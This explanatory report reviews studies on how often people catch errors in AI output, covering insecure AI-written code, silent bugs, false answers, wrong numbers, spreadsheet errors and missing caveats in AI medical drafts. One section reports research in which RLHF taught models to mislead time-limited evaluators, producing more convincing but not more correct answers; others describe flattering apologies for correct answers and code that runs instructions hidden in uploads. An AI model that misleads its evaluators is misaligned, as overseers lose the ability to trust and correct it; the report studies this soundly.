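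One task was to rebuild the part of an application that imports uploaded archives. The agent Kimi-K3 wrote the code, tested it, and fixed a bug that affected corrupt archives. The code passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests because it would execute instructions hidden in an uploaded file. Two other agents avoided this flaw by using a safer version of the same file reader. When agents test their own work, they remove many visible errors before the user sees the program, so a larger share of the remaining errors is likely to be latent.

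Wu and colleagues also added a one-sentence reminder to make the program secure and reran the tests with four of the agents. The share of GPT-5.6-Sol's programs that passed both sets of tests rose from 25% to 46%. Two other agents improved by 16 or 17 percentage points, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro by only about one. Users who can't recognise any of the flaws can therefore still reduce their number by adding a reminder.

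These rates don't apply to everyday requests, because each task recreates a part of a program where a real vulnerability occurred, and Wu and colleagues favoured vulnerabilities that were difficult to fix. The rates are lower on BaxBench, an older set of tasks that involve writing the part of a web application that runs on a server. In BaxBench's original results, attacks succeeded against roughly half of the working programs, according to *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026). In newer tests from *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), attacks succeeded against about 30% of working programs when the request didn't mention security (9 of 26, 7 of 23 and 6 of 24 in three runs of 28 scenarios each).

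Published code appears safer still. In *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) examined 7,703 files on the code-sharing site GitHub explicitly credited to AI tools, mostly ChatGPT, and found no identifiable vulnerability in 87.9% of them. But a single file is usually only part of a program, many of the files involved AI-written documentation, and the analysis may have missed some flaws. The true vulnerability rate for an ordinary user's program could be well above or below any of these studies' figures. Even the lowest rate would mean that many people are running insecure software without knowing it.

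### Programs that run but give wrong results

Code can also contain what programmers call a silent bug, an error that lets the program run normally but makes its output wrong. Suppose the shop owner asks for a program that adds up the month's sales, and it mistakenly includes cancelled orders. It prints a plausible total. The only sign of the error is that number, which the owner might notice is wrong if it looks far too high or doesn't match the bank statement.

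Some silent bugs appear only with certain inputs. In Perry and colleagues' encryption task, 9% of the people with the assistant, and nobody without it, submitted code that worked only for messages of certain sizes. A test with a message of one of those sizes would have raised no suspicion. In the C task, Participant 1045's function printed numbers correctly when tested, but it reserved too little memory for the text, and some numbers could exceed its limits.

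Other bugs appear only when several people use a program at once. One task that Bappy and colleagues offered participants was to repair a program that stored every uploaded file in the same temporary location. The program worked for one person at a time but could mix up files when several people uploaded them at once. Someone who builds a program like this and tests it alone will probably never see the problem.

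People also overlook errors in written answers about programming. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, analysed ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow and found incorrect information in 52% of them. When 12 programmers took part in a user study, they overlooked the misinformation 39% of the time. They tended to catch obvious mistakes and miss those they could have found only by running code or reading documentation. The study used an early version of ChatGPT, so the 52% error rate is out of date. The 39% figure may be too, because the errors that remain in newer models' answers may be less obvious.

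### People who build software without reading the code

Many people now create software by describing what they want and letting AI do most of the programming, a practice known as vibe coding. Jha et al. (2026) point out in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* that experienced developers may be able to inspect the code, but people with little programming knowledge may struggle to find vulnerabilities in their own applications.

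For *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders, split evenly among professional developers, novices and people with no programming training. The three groups had similar opinions of AI-written code, including on whether it can look correct while hiding deeper problems. Their behavior differed more. About 45% of the professionals said they always checked the code before using it, while the only respondents who said they never checked it had no programming training. People in this group were also more likely than the others to give up on fixing a program because they couldn't understand the code.

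These are people's own accounts, and some respondents may have counted a quick trial run as a check. If the answers are accurate, many untrained users know that AI-written code is often flawed but can't tell which programs have flaws.

People who can't read code may be unable to fix even the errors that everyone notices. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) mentions Chou and colleagues' study of livestreamed vibe coding, in which one user who couldn't diagnose the errors pasted 31 error messages in a row back into the chat. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), an earlier review by Fawzy and colleagues of 101 blogs, forum posts and other practitioner sources, also describes people who can build software but can't debug it. Many of the vibe coders in these sources skipped testing or asked the AI to check its own work.

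Few studies have directly tested how well non-programmers spot errors in AI-written code. Fawzy and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Virk and Liu in which business users who analysed data with such code couldn't reliably detect errors, even after explicit warnings. That study didn't cover security, so the evidence for ranking security flaws as the hardest to detect still comes mostly from experiments with programmers. Non-programmers probably detect fewer security flaws than programmers do, since they can't check the code itself.

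The shop owner can still make some security checks, such as logging out and trying to open a page that should be private, or creating two customer accounts and seeing whether one can view the other's orders. In Wu and colleagues' tests, fewer than 1% of the agents' attempts prevented programs from revealing data they should have withheld, the lowest rate for any kind of weakness. Anyone who opened the right page could see some of these leaks, but others appear only to someone who inspects the data the server sends.

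## Experiments with false statements and wrong numbers

A chatbot's wrong fact or sum doesn't trigger an error message, so the reader has to judge the answer. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested how well people do this. They asked 32 language models questions on five subjects and showed answers to people recruited online, most of them non-experts. Participants judged each answer correct, incorrect or evasive, or said they weren't sure.

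The researchers also asked people how hard the questions were, and used the replies to estimate what share of average people would fail each one. The table gives an example from each subject and a check a layperson could make.

| Subject | Example | Expected failures | A reasonable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add 24427 and 7120 | 35% | Redo the sum |
| Anagrams | Unscramble "ngiotuq" | 50% | Compare the letters |
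| Geography | Name the most populous city less than 39 km from Akil | Almost 100% | Use a map and population figures |
| Science | Say what happens when light shines through a diamond | 37% | Look up the physics |
| Rearranging text | List a patient's prescribed drugs in alphabetical order | 65% | Compare the list with the original |

The dangerous mistake is to accept a wrong answer. Easy additions and a wider range of anagrams were the only questions on which participants made this mistake rarely enough for the answers to be safe. According to the paper's abstract, the newer models had no range of easy questions in which people could reliably spot the errors, but that claim is too strong given these two exceptions.

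The anagrams show that a question can be hard to answer but easy to check. Few people could unscramble "elmtweoascnednkg", but anyone can confirm that "acknowledgements" uses the same letters. In contrast, a wrong city near Akil looks as plausible as the right one, and nothing in the conversation shows that it is wrong.

Participants also didn't reject answers to hard questions more often, even though people can tell roughly which questions are hard and the models made more errors on them. The news site Futurism reported that participants misjudged answers between 10% and 40% of the time. That range covers all wrong judgements, so it isn't a detection rate.

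The models in the study all date from 2023 or earlier, and the study left out models that use tools such as calculators. Current chatbots make far fewer mistakes on questions like these. The findings about people may hold longer than the findings about the models, since a false claim about an obscure city is no easier to spot than it was in 2023.

Mathematical proofs are harder to check than anagrams, even for people with some training. In *Evaluating language models for mathematics through interactions*, Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2024) built a website called CheckMate, where people with varying mathematical experience used a chatbot to help prove university-level theorems. Participants said before each problem how confident they were that they could solve it alone, and afterwards rated each of the chatbot's answers from 0 to 6 for correctness. Some participants who had doubted they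 could solve a problem gave full marks to wrong answers.

These are individual cases from early models, up to GPT-4, and the study doesn't estimate how common such cases were. But they show that when users rate answers, a high rating may mean only that the user couldn't find the mistake.

Challenging the chatbot wasn't a reliable check either. Some participants pointed out a mistake and received an apology followed by another faulty answer. In a separate case study, a researcher asked the model how certain it was, and it began to apologise for a correct answer. A user who took the apology as proof of an error would have rejected that answer.

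### Why the size of a wrong number matters

People can sometimes catch a wrong number without knowing the right one, because a rough estimate can rule out some results. For example, new flooring for a 14-by-11-foot room at $4.80 per square foot costs exactly 14 × 11 × $4.80 = $739.20. Rounding to 15 × 10 × $5 gives an estimate of $750.

If a chatbot misplaces the decimal point and answers $7,392, the estimate is enough to reveal the error. If it answers $761.38, which is 3% too high, the estimate doesn't help, because it is about $11 away from both the right answer and the wrong one. Rounding can easily shift an estimate by 5% or 10%, so an estimate can't reveal smaller errors. To catch the 3% error, the person would have to redo the calculation exactly.

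However, *When calculators lie* (LaCour, Cantú and Davis, 2019) cites earlier research in which students almost never made a rough estimate before calculating and tended not to evaluate the answer afterwards. The paper's experiments measured how often students noticed a wrong number when nobody had warned them.

The students believed they were testing a tutoring program, but the researchers had rigged its on-screen calculator to give wrong answers to certain problems. They counted a student as suspicious if the student typed the calculation in again or replaced the calculator's answer with the correct one. Each percentage below includes only the students who used the calculator on that problem.

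| Calculation | Correct answer | Calculator's answer | Students who showed suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 − 1942 | 52 | 60 (15% added) | 21% (20 of 94) |
| 1994 − 1942 | 52 | 114 (120% added) | 61% (53 of 87) |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | 648 (15% added) | 7% (8 of 109) |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | About 1,240 (120% added) | 15% (16 of 110) |
| −9 × −7 | 63 | −63 | 58% (42 of 72) |
| 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | 3.45 | 26% (26 of 99) |

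Students noticed the larger errors more often, but the type of calculation mattered at least as much. Two years in the same century can't be 114 years apart, and many people can subtract them in their head. Few people know offhand roughly what 6,766 ÷ 12 is, so most students accepted an answer more than twice the correct one. In small pilot tests, inflating answers by 30%, 60% or 90% did not substantially increase suspicion.

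The wording mattered too. Some students got bare numbers, while others got a story in which the subtraction gave a grandmother's age and the division gave the price of a university credit hour. When LaCour and colleagues compared their experiments, the larger errors clearly raised suspicion only among students who got the stories. People know that a grandmother is unlikely to be 114, but they can tell that the bare number 114 is wrong only from the arithmetic. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's error should be easier to notice in the price of a floor than in an unlabelled column of figures.

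Effort alone made little difference. In a third experiment, the researchers offered high scorers a chance to win a gift card. Students did better on the mathematics questions, but they weren't significantly more suspicious of the calculator. With 120% added, 53 of 96 students showed suspicion on the subtraction and 28 of 94 on the division. (These counts give 55% and 30%, although the paper prints 52% and 38%.)

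Few students mentioned the problem when the error was small. In the first experiment, only 4 of the 120 students with a rigged calculator expressed suspicion when the program asked for feedback at the end, although 20 had shown suspicion on the subtraction alone. False alarms were also rare among students whose calculator worked. Fewer than 2% of them retyped the subtraction, and none retyped the division.

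About four in ten students showed no suspicion of a subtraction that was wrong by 62 years. People have good reason to trust a calculator more than a chatbot, so they might be quicker to doubt the same number from a chatbot. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the claim in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) that obvious hallucinations are easy to catch.

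Ricketts (1990), in *Powers-of-Ten Information Biases*, studied figures that were all too large or too small by the same power of ten. People seldom noticed the error, and they did not do significantly better when it was larger or when they were specifically told to look for it. Because every figure was wrong by the same factor, the figures were consistent with one another, and people had to compare them with something outside the report. A chatbot that mistakes thousands for millions throughout a table would create the same difficulty. The misplaced decimal point in the flooring example is easier to catch because the room's size and the price per square foot are still correct.

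### Errors in spreadsheets

Aurigemma and Panko (2010) point out in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* that a spreadsheet error usually just produces an incorrect number, which users may not recognise as incorrect. A chatbot's wrong answer to a sum can go unnoticed in the same way.

In most of the experiments, researchers planted errors in a spreadsheet and asked people to find them. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999), 60 students working alone found 63% of the eight errors planted in a spreadsheet. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports an average of 60% across nine such experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total.

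The average hides large differences between kinds of error. Aurigemma and Panko reproduce results from a 2004 study by Warren Anderson, in which 65 people with an average of almost seven years' spreadsheet experience inspected the same spreadsheet. These are some of the errors and the share of people who found each one:

| Planted error | Found by |
|---|---|
| A formula omits a variable | 58% |
| A formula contains the number 25 instead of a reference to cell C25 | 55% |
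| A formula adds the wrong cell | 42% |
| A formula adds instead of multiplying | 38% |
| The data contains a typing error | 32% |
| A formula sums values that it shouldn't | 17% |
| A number is stored as text | 15% |
| A lookup formula is faulty | 6% |

The typing error in the data is most like a wrong number from a chatbot, since there is no formula to inspect. About two-thirds of these experienced users missed it. Some of the other differences probably reflect how well people knew the software, because someone who has never used a lookup formula can't tell whether it is faulty. *Effects of error factors and prior incremental practice on spreadsheet error detection* (2001) likewise found that detection depended on the type of error, how prominent it was, and practice at finding errors.

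Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, because researchers tend to choose errors that are simple to define. This could also affect many chatbot experiments. Aurigemma and Panko tested this by having students inspect spreadsheets containing real mistakes by other students. The inspectors found 54 of the 97 errors (56%), close to the usual rate for planted ones. Microsoft Excel's built-in error checker was almost useless on the same spreadsheets.

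Panko describes an experiment by Galletta and colleagues in which experienced spreadsheet users worked faster than others but found no larger share of the errors, while qualified accountants found slightly more than other people. Missing some errors seems normal in any kind of checking. In the proofreading studies that Panko collected, people found 81% of simple spelling errors and 66% of more complex ones, even though spelling errors are visible on the page and need no calculation.

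### Knowledge and the feeling of knowledge

The calculator experiments included a test of numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers. In all three experiments, students who scored higher were more likely to become suspicious. This fits with CheckMate, where some people who doubted their ability to solve a problem accepted faulty solutions.

But feeling familiar with a topic can have the opposite effect. *The Decision to Verify* reports an experiment in which 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions. Beside each question was a chatbot's answer, which was wrong half the time. One question asked which animals other than primates first showed that they could recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, and the chatbot's wrong answer was Asian elephants.

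When the chatbot was wrong, people who felt more familiar with the topic were less likely to choose the right answer. Their odds were about 36% lower for each standard deviation of familiarity. They may have mistaken a vague memory of elephants and mirrors for knowledge of which animals came first. People who rated their understanding of chatbots and AI more highly did better, with odds about 50% higher for each standard deviation.

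Participants also rated how difficult each question was for the chatbot. Those who rated a question as harder were much more likely to answer it correctly when the chatbot was wrong, but much less likely to when the chatbot was right. So in terms of signal detection theory, doubt lowered their threshold for rejecting an answer but did not help them tell wrong answers from right ones.

### Access to other sources

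A browser extension recorded which websites and other AI tools the participants in that experiment consulted. Of the 199 people, 82 visited at least one non-AI website for every question, and 63 never visited one. Whether people checked depended far more on the person than on the question, and they were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong.

Visiting more of these websites did not make people significantly more accurate. But the researchers had chosen questions on which search results conflict, and the chatbot's wrong answers were common in those results. A search would probably help more with an ordinary false statement, such as the claim that both of Marie Curie's Nobel Prizes were in physics. People who consulted more AI sources were more accurate when the original chatbot was right, but not significantly so when it was wrong. A second chatbot may therefore be better at confirming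 a true answer than at exposing a false one, at least for questions that mislead many chatbots.

Search results can make a false statement more convincing. Huang and Hong (2025), in *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, showed 15 people ChatGPT's answers to 30 questions about Alzheimer's disease. Two answers were wrong: that people have occasionally recovered from the disease, and that tremor is a common symptom. Participants judged the answers from memory, then again alongside ten Google results for each question.

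Seeing the search results made participants more likely to accept both wrong and right answers. On average, the number of wrong answers they accepted rose from 1 to 1.47 out of 2, and the number of right answers rose from 19.6 to 21.7 out of 28.

The study counted "I'm not sure" as a rejection, which makes people look better at detecting errors than they were. Most rejections before the search were expressions of doubt, since only three people said the answer about recovery was wrong and nobody said the answer about tremor was. The search results mentioned tremor in connection with Parkinson's disease but did not make clear that it isn't typical of Alzheimer's, so a hurried reader could take them as support for the wrong answer. People who clicked on more links accepted fewer wrong answers.

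This study had 15 young, technically minded participants and only two wrong answers, so it can't show how often searching leads people to accept a wrong answer. The increase in accepted wrong answers narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052), and seeing each answer a second time could itself have made people more comfortable with it.

### Length, confidence and warmth

The way a chatbot presents an answer can change how much people believe it. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the accuracy of those answers. People tended to overestimate the accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence, people became better at telling right answers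 from wrong ones. Such wording is useful provided that the chatbot sounds unsure when it is more likely to be wrong.

Friendliness has a less certain effect. *The Decision to Verify* assigned each participant to a neutral chatbot or a warm one. Both gave the same answers, but the warm one added emojis, emotional language and an opening such as "Amazing question!" When the answer was wrong, participants' odds of agreeing with it were about twice as high with the warm chatbot (p = 0.030). The paper concludes that warmth increases overreliance.

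But warmth had almost as large an effect on agreement with right answers, where the odds of agreeing were about 1.9 times as high (p = 0.057). The simplest explanation is that people agreed more with the warm chatbot whether it was right or wrong. Warmth also did not significantly reduce the share of people who chose the correct option when the chatbot was wrong. Some of those who disagreed with the neutral chatbot may have rejected its false statement but chosen another wrong option.

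### Training on human approval

Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If raters can't spot certain errors, the training may reward answers that contain them. Training on the ratings from CheckMate would have rewarded a faulty proof whenever a participant gave it full marks.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then asked people to judge the results within a few minutes. The training made the models' answers more convincing but no more correct, and the evaluators accepted wrong answers more often than before. The researchers deliberately used evaluators with limited time, like many ordinary users, so people with longer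 to check might have accepted fewer wrong answers.

Zhou and colleagues found a related change in what models do when they can't answer. The earliest models often produced text that didn't address the question, which readers could easily recognise as a failure. Models trained to follow instructions or trained on human feedback gave far fewer of these non-answers but more plausible wrong answers. By GPT-4, non-answers had almost disappeared. The later models also gave more correct answers, so users benefited overall, but a larger share of the remaining failures was hard to detect. The comparison ends with models from 2023, and developers can train newer ones to admit uncertainty.

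### The effect of being told to judge

Most of these experiments asked people to judge whether something was correct, which ordinary users seldom stop to do. Participants who must judge every answer consider each time whether it might be wrong, and their lucky guesses count as detections.

Experiments can also make people check more than they normally would. *The Decision to Verify* put a web search button on every question page, and about two-fifths of participants visited an outside website for all six questions. In Ding and colleagues' study, people asked a chatbot their own questions and looked at the citations for fewer than one answer in ten. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large.

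Time spent checking also matters. The students who found 63% of the planted spreadsheet errors had to keep looking for 45 minutes. Another group, who could stop when they felt they had done all they could, stopped after 32 minutes on average and found 52% (Panko, 2006, *Compliance-Appropriate Spreadsheet Testing*). A person reading a chatbot's answer about flooring will probably spend less than a minute on it.

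The calculator experiments come closer to ordinary use, because nobody warned the students about errors or told them to look for any. Only 7% and 21% of them reacted to the 15% errors, compared with an average detection rate of 60% in the spreadsheet experiments. Part of that difference must come from the tasks being different, so it doesn't measure the effect of the instructions.

A direct test would give the same errors to people with and without a warning. Ricketts made such a comparison and found no significant benefit from specific instructions, perhaps because people who knew an error might exist still had nothing to compare the figures with. Instructions probably inflate detection most when a quick check would expose the error, as with a simple sum or a well-known fact, and least when even a suspicious reader wouldn't know where to look.

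## Experiments with missing caveats and one-sided answers

Suppose someone in the UK orders curtains online, made to fit their window, and doesn't like them. They ask a chatbot whether they have a right to send them back. A complete answer might read:

> For most things you buy online, you can cancel within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. The seller must refund you within 14 days of getting the goods back. This right doesn't cover goods made to your measurements.

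Now delete the last sentence:

> For most things you buy online, you can cancel within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. The seller must refund you within 14 days of getting the goods back.

Both remaining sentences are true, but the buyer will probably conclude, wrongly, that they are entitled to a refund. Only the word "most" hints at the exception. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that missing information leaves no text to inspect.

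This and omission neglect are the theoretical reasons for ranking missing caveats among the errors users are least likely to detect. Experiments have supported that prediction less than one might expect.

### One-sided answers

In *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses*, Łajewska, Balog and colleagues (2024) tested false and incomplete answers on crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. In the first of two studies, 96 workers each read answers to ten questions. Some answers were wrong, and some came with a source. One wrong answer recommended Penedès in Spain for its Malbec, which the region doesn't produce. The correct version recommended Mendoza in Argentina.

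In the second study, 27 workers read answers to ten questions on broad or controversial topics. Each answer had three versions. One covered several viewpoints equally, one mentioned several but developed only one, and one gave a single viewpoint. For example, the single-viewpoint answer on Watergate described only the damage to President Nixon's reputation, while the full answer added that his reputation later partly recovered.

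Workers rated each answer on four-point scales. They did not give wrong answers clearly lower ratings for correctness than right ones. The paper reports no significant effect, but it also gives a p-value of 0.014, below its own threshold of 0.05, so there may have been a very small effect. Workers who felt familiar with a topic were not significantly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Workers did rate one-sided answers as less diverse. Which version they saw had a medium-sized effect on those ratings, meaning that it explained 6% to 14% of the variation on the paper's scale of effect sizes.

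At face value, this counts against the prediction, because people noticed what was missing more readily than what was false. The rating questions may have helped, since workers had to say how diverse and balanced each answer was, and the researchers explained what they meant by balance. But workers in the first study also had to rate factual correctness, and that didn't help them much. No one had a complete version to compare with, because each worker saw only one version of each answer. At most, they could compare a one-sided answer with fuller answers to other questions.

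A more likely explanation is that one-sidedness is visible in the text. Anyone who knows that a topic is controversial can see that an answer gives only one side, even if they couldn't say what the other side is. This fits the second study's finding that familiarity with the topic had no significant effect on the ratings, though 27 people is a small sample. The curtain buyer has no such clue, because nothing in a question about returns suggests that made-to-measure goods are treated differently.

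Workers also had to explain in their own words how satisfied they were. In the first study, 156 of the 960 comments mentioned missing or incomplete information, even though the researchers hadn't deliberately made those answers incomplete. People evidently often feel that an answer lacks something, but they can't tell from that feeling what is missing or whether it matters.

The experiment shows that readers can notice some gaps when asked about them. It provides much less evidence on whether they notice missing caveats, because the workers never had to spot a specific exception they didn't know about.

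### Doctors reviewing AI drafts

Doctors know many of the warnings that a medical answer should contain, so patients would probably notice no more missing warnings than the doctors did.

In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four drafts that contained significant errors. One misspelled the name of a medicine, and one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. Another missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general information about stomach viruses for a child with symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

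At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that the doctors caught roughly 25% to 33% of the omissions and a similar share of the objective errors. Five of the 20 doctors caught the missed ketoacidosis. Four errors are too few to establish that the two types are equally hard to notice, since the result depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose. A misspelled medicine, for example, is easy to skim past. The ketoacidosis draft wasn't purely an omission, because it also contained a wrong explanation that a doctor could disagree with.

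Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, collected more detailed data, but from only three clinicians, who were also co-authors. In 38 reviews, the clinicians worked without computer-generated hints. They read a medical record or consultation transcript alongside an AI-written summary, marked important sentences that the summary had left out, and then edited the summary. They found 50% of the omissions on average, but individual rates were 70%, 63% and 20%. They removed or rewrote 47% of the summary sentences that the source didn't support.

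These two percentages are less comparable than they look. One clinician reported rewriting most summaries from scratch, which would remove false sentences whether or not the clinician had noticed them. For omissions, the clinicians marked about 33 sentences per review, and only about 15% of those matched the answer key, which an AI model had produced. A person who marks many sentences will find more omissions by chance. The clinicians also had the full source, knew to look for gaps, and spent about 11 minutes on each review.

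| Readers | Task | Omissions found | False statements found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 primary care doctors | Edit AI-drafted replies to patients | About a quarter to a third | About a quarter to a third |
| 3 clinicians | Compare AI summaries with their sources | 50% | 47% removed or rewritten |
| 12 radiologists | Find missing words in text | 62% | Not measured |

The radiologists' figure comes from a study by Shen and colleagues that Fox and colleagues cite. In that study, readers could detect missing words from the text itself, for example when a sentence no longer made sense, which probably explains the higher rate.

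Some researchers, including O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), still argue that omissions are especially hard to catch. They reviewed software that listens to medical consultations and drafts the notes, but their review, *For the record*, doesn't compare how often people catch omissions and false statements. The two studies that allow a rough comparison show no clear difference in how often clinicians catch each.

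The prediction could still hold for ordinary users. A doctor who reads about a vomiting, thirsty child may think of diabetes and notice that the reply doesn't mention it, but the child's parent probably won't. The parent will also find false statements harder to judge than the doctor does, but can at least look them up. None of these experiments gave lay readers an answer with one decisive caveat removed, so ranking missing caveats as hard to detect still rests mainly on theory.

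### Asking a chatbot what is missing

A user who suspects a gap could ask a chatbot to look for it. Fox and colleagues tested something similar with AI-written notes of medical consultations. They created 500 pairs, each with a sound note and a version containing one error. Most of the errors were deletions, such as a missing allergy or examination result, and the rest were additions or alterations. They then had AI models judge the notes against transcripts of the consultations.

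The models scored both notes in each pair, and guessing would have ranked the faulty note lower half the time. They ranked it lower 79% to 94% of the time when it had added or altered content, depending on how the researchers set up the task, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it had omissions.

Telling the models to check for completeness mostly made them flag more notes, whether or not anything was missing. In one setup, a model flagged 40% of the notes with omissions but also 32% of the complete ones, a sensitivity (d′) of only about 0.23. A model from another company did better, flagging about 20% of the notes with omissions and at most 3.6% of the complete ones.

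Changing the task helped more. In the most carefully controlled method, a model first listed the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, then checked whether the note contained each one. This caught 24.6% of the omissions with a false alarm rate of 2.7% (d′ of about 1.24). Doing both steps in a single request caught 36.9% with a false alarm rate of 6.2% (d′ of about 1.20). Both methods replaced the vague question of whether anything was missing with a series of specific checks, but they still missed most omissions.

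The curtain buyer could do the same by asking, "Which goods can't I return?" and comparing the list with the purchase. That would probably work better than asking whether the answer was complete. But Fox and colleagues' models worked from a transcript, which the buyer doesn't have. A chatbot that left out the exception the first time could also leave it out of the list.

### How often AI summaries leave things out

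Omissions are often the most common error in AI-written medical documents. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation by Kahl and colleagues in which clinicians found 46 omissions but only five unsupported statements in 147 AI-written chart summaries. The gap was much smaller in a study of emergency department summaries written by GPT-4, where 47% contained omissions and 42% unsupported statements. Fox and colleagues report that omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in three audits of AI-written notes.

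Reviewers can count only the omissions they notice, so the true shares may be higher. Automated audits also miss omissions. In Fox and colleagues' audit of three commercial products, 87 of 565 notes (15%) had a confirmed omission. But the AI models that checked each suspected error confirmed only 6% of the suspected omissions, compared with 32% of the suspected wrong doses. Many of the rejected omissions may have been trivial or not omissions at all, but AI models detect omissions poorly, so some were probably real.

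Omissions are common, but they are not necessarily more dangerous than invented content. O'Kane and colleagues report that 16.7% of omissions were serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected, compared with 44% of invented sentences. They also cite a comparison in which AI-written summaries left out less than clinicians' summaries but contained more unsupported material.

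These figures all come from summaries of a known source. They don't show how often chatbots leave out caveats when someone asks about curtains or back pain, where there is no transcript to compare the answer with. The figures also depend heavily on what the auditors count. When Fox and colleagues changed only the review instructions, the share of notes with something to report ranged from 28% to 97%.

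### When an omission is an error

No answer can include every caveat, and a chatbot that tried would bury the important ones. Doctors also leave out most of what they know when they write a summary. Lin and colleagues used an AI model to compare 2.9 million sentences from hospital notes with the summaries doctors later wrote. The summaries directly included the content of only 5.9% of the sentences, and 63.5% of the sentences had no connection to anything in the summary.

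So an omission can't count as an error just because something is missing. Bedi and colleagues require two things: the content must be important enough to belong in a good summary, and the summary must not already cover it. For a chatbot's answer, importance depends on the person asking. A missing caveat is an error if it passes all three parts of this test:

1. The caveat applies to the user, or could well apply given what they have said.
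2. Knowing it would change what the user should conclude or do.
3. The rest of the answer doesn't already make the point.

Here is how the test works for online purchases.

| The user wants to return | The answer leaves out | Is it an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Made-to-measure curtains | The exception for made-to-measure goods | Yes, because it reverses the answer |
| A standard kettle | The exception for made-to-measure goods | No, because it doesn't apply |
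| Made-to-measure curtains | The exception for newspapers and magazines | No, because it doesn't apply |
| "Something I'm about to buy online" | The exception for made-to-measure goods | Probably, because it could well apply |

The last case is the hardest, because the chatbot doesn't know what the user is buying. It could ask. Otherwise, a caveat is worth including if the expected loss from leaving it out is greater than the cost of reading it:

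chance that it applies × loss if it applies > cost of the extra words

Suppose one in 50 people who ask this question is about to order made-to-measure goods and would lose £200 by relying on the shorter answer. The expected loss is £4 per person, which easily justifies one more sentence. If one in 1,000 would lose £3 on magazines, the expected loss is 0.3 pence, and the chatbot can reasonably leave that exception out. These numbers are invented, and real ones would often be hard to estimate, but they show why a rare caveat can still be essential when the harm is severe, as with a dangerous drug interaction.

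People can still disagree about what is important, but written criteria help. When Fox and colleagues had two AI models rate the importance of medical details without written criteria, the models agreed only slightly more than they would by chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With written criteria, the kappa was 0.66, although that comparison used a different pair of models and different details.

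The test is stricter than the definitions in some of these studies. In one of Bedi and colleagues' examples, a man sees his doctor about breathlessness and heart failure. The AI-written summary leaves out that he has no vision problems after an earlier cataract operation and that the doctor is happy with his recovery from it. The study counts both as omissions, but they probably wouldn't change what the next doctor does, so by this test neither is an error. Leaving out his new heart medicine would be one.

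Ordinary users can't easily apply the test to an answer, because they would need to know which caveat is missing. It is more useful to researchers and auditors who already know the caveat and want to decide whether omitting it matters.

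## Conversation records: which failures users object to

In most of the experiments, people knew a researcher wanted their opinion of an answer. Records of real conversations show what people type when nobody has asked them to judge anything. Potts and Sudhof analysed 100,000 English-language conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their conversations with identifying details removed.

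Three AI models tagged each conversation with signals, such as a factual error by the chatbot or a correction by the user. One of the models then used these signals to classify each conversation by whether the chatbot had failed and whether the user had reacted. It found failures in 62,557 conversations.

| Label | What happened | Share of failures | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | The user reacted, for example by correcting the chatbot, complaining or repeating the request | 12% | 7,500 |
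| Invisible | The user did not react | 79% | 49,400 |
| Mixed | The user reacted to one problem but not to another | 9% | 5,600 |

Users objected to something in about a fifth of the failed conversations. When a conversation fails in more than one way, a user might correct a wrong fact but not mention that the chatbot also dropped one of their requirements.

### Patterns of failure

Potts and Sudhof describe eight patterns of failure. In the "confidence trap", the pattern most like the false statements and wrong numbers in the experiments, the chatbot gives wrong information with unwarranted certainty and the user doesn't challenge it. Sometimes the user's next message builds on the wrong answer, which is good evidence that they believed it. A conversation can also count as a confidence trap if the user just stops replying, even though that doesn't show whether they believed the answer.

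Several other patterns also correspond to particular types of error:

| Pattern | What happens | Error types it could involve |
|---|---|---|
| Silent mismatch | The chatbot gives a plausible answer to a different question | Off-instruction text |
| Contradiction unravel | The chatbot reverses an earlier claim without admitting it | False statement, wrong number |
| Death spiral | The user keeps correcting the chatbot and gets much the same answer back | Code that will not run, or anything else the user has noticed |
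| Walkaway | The user leaves with the problem unsolved and says nothing | Any |

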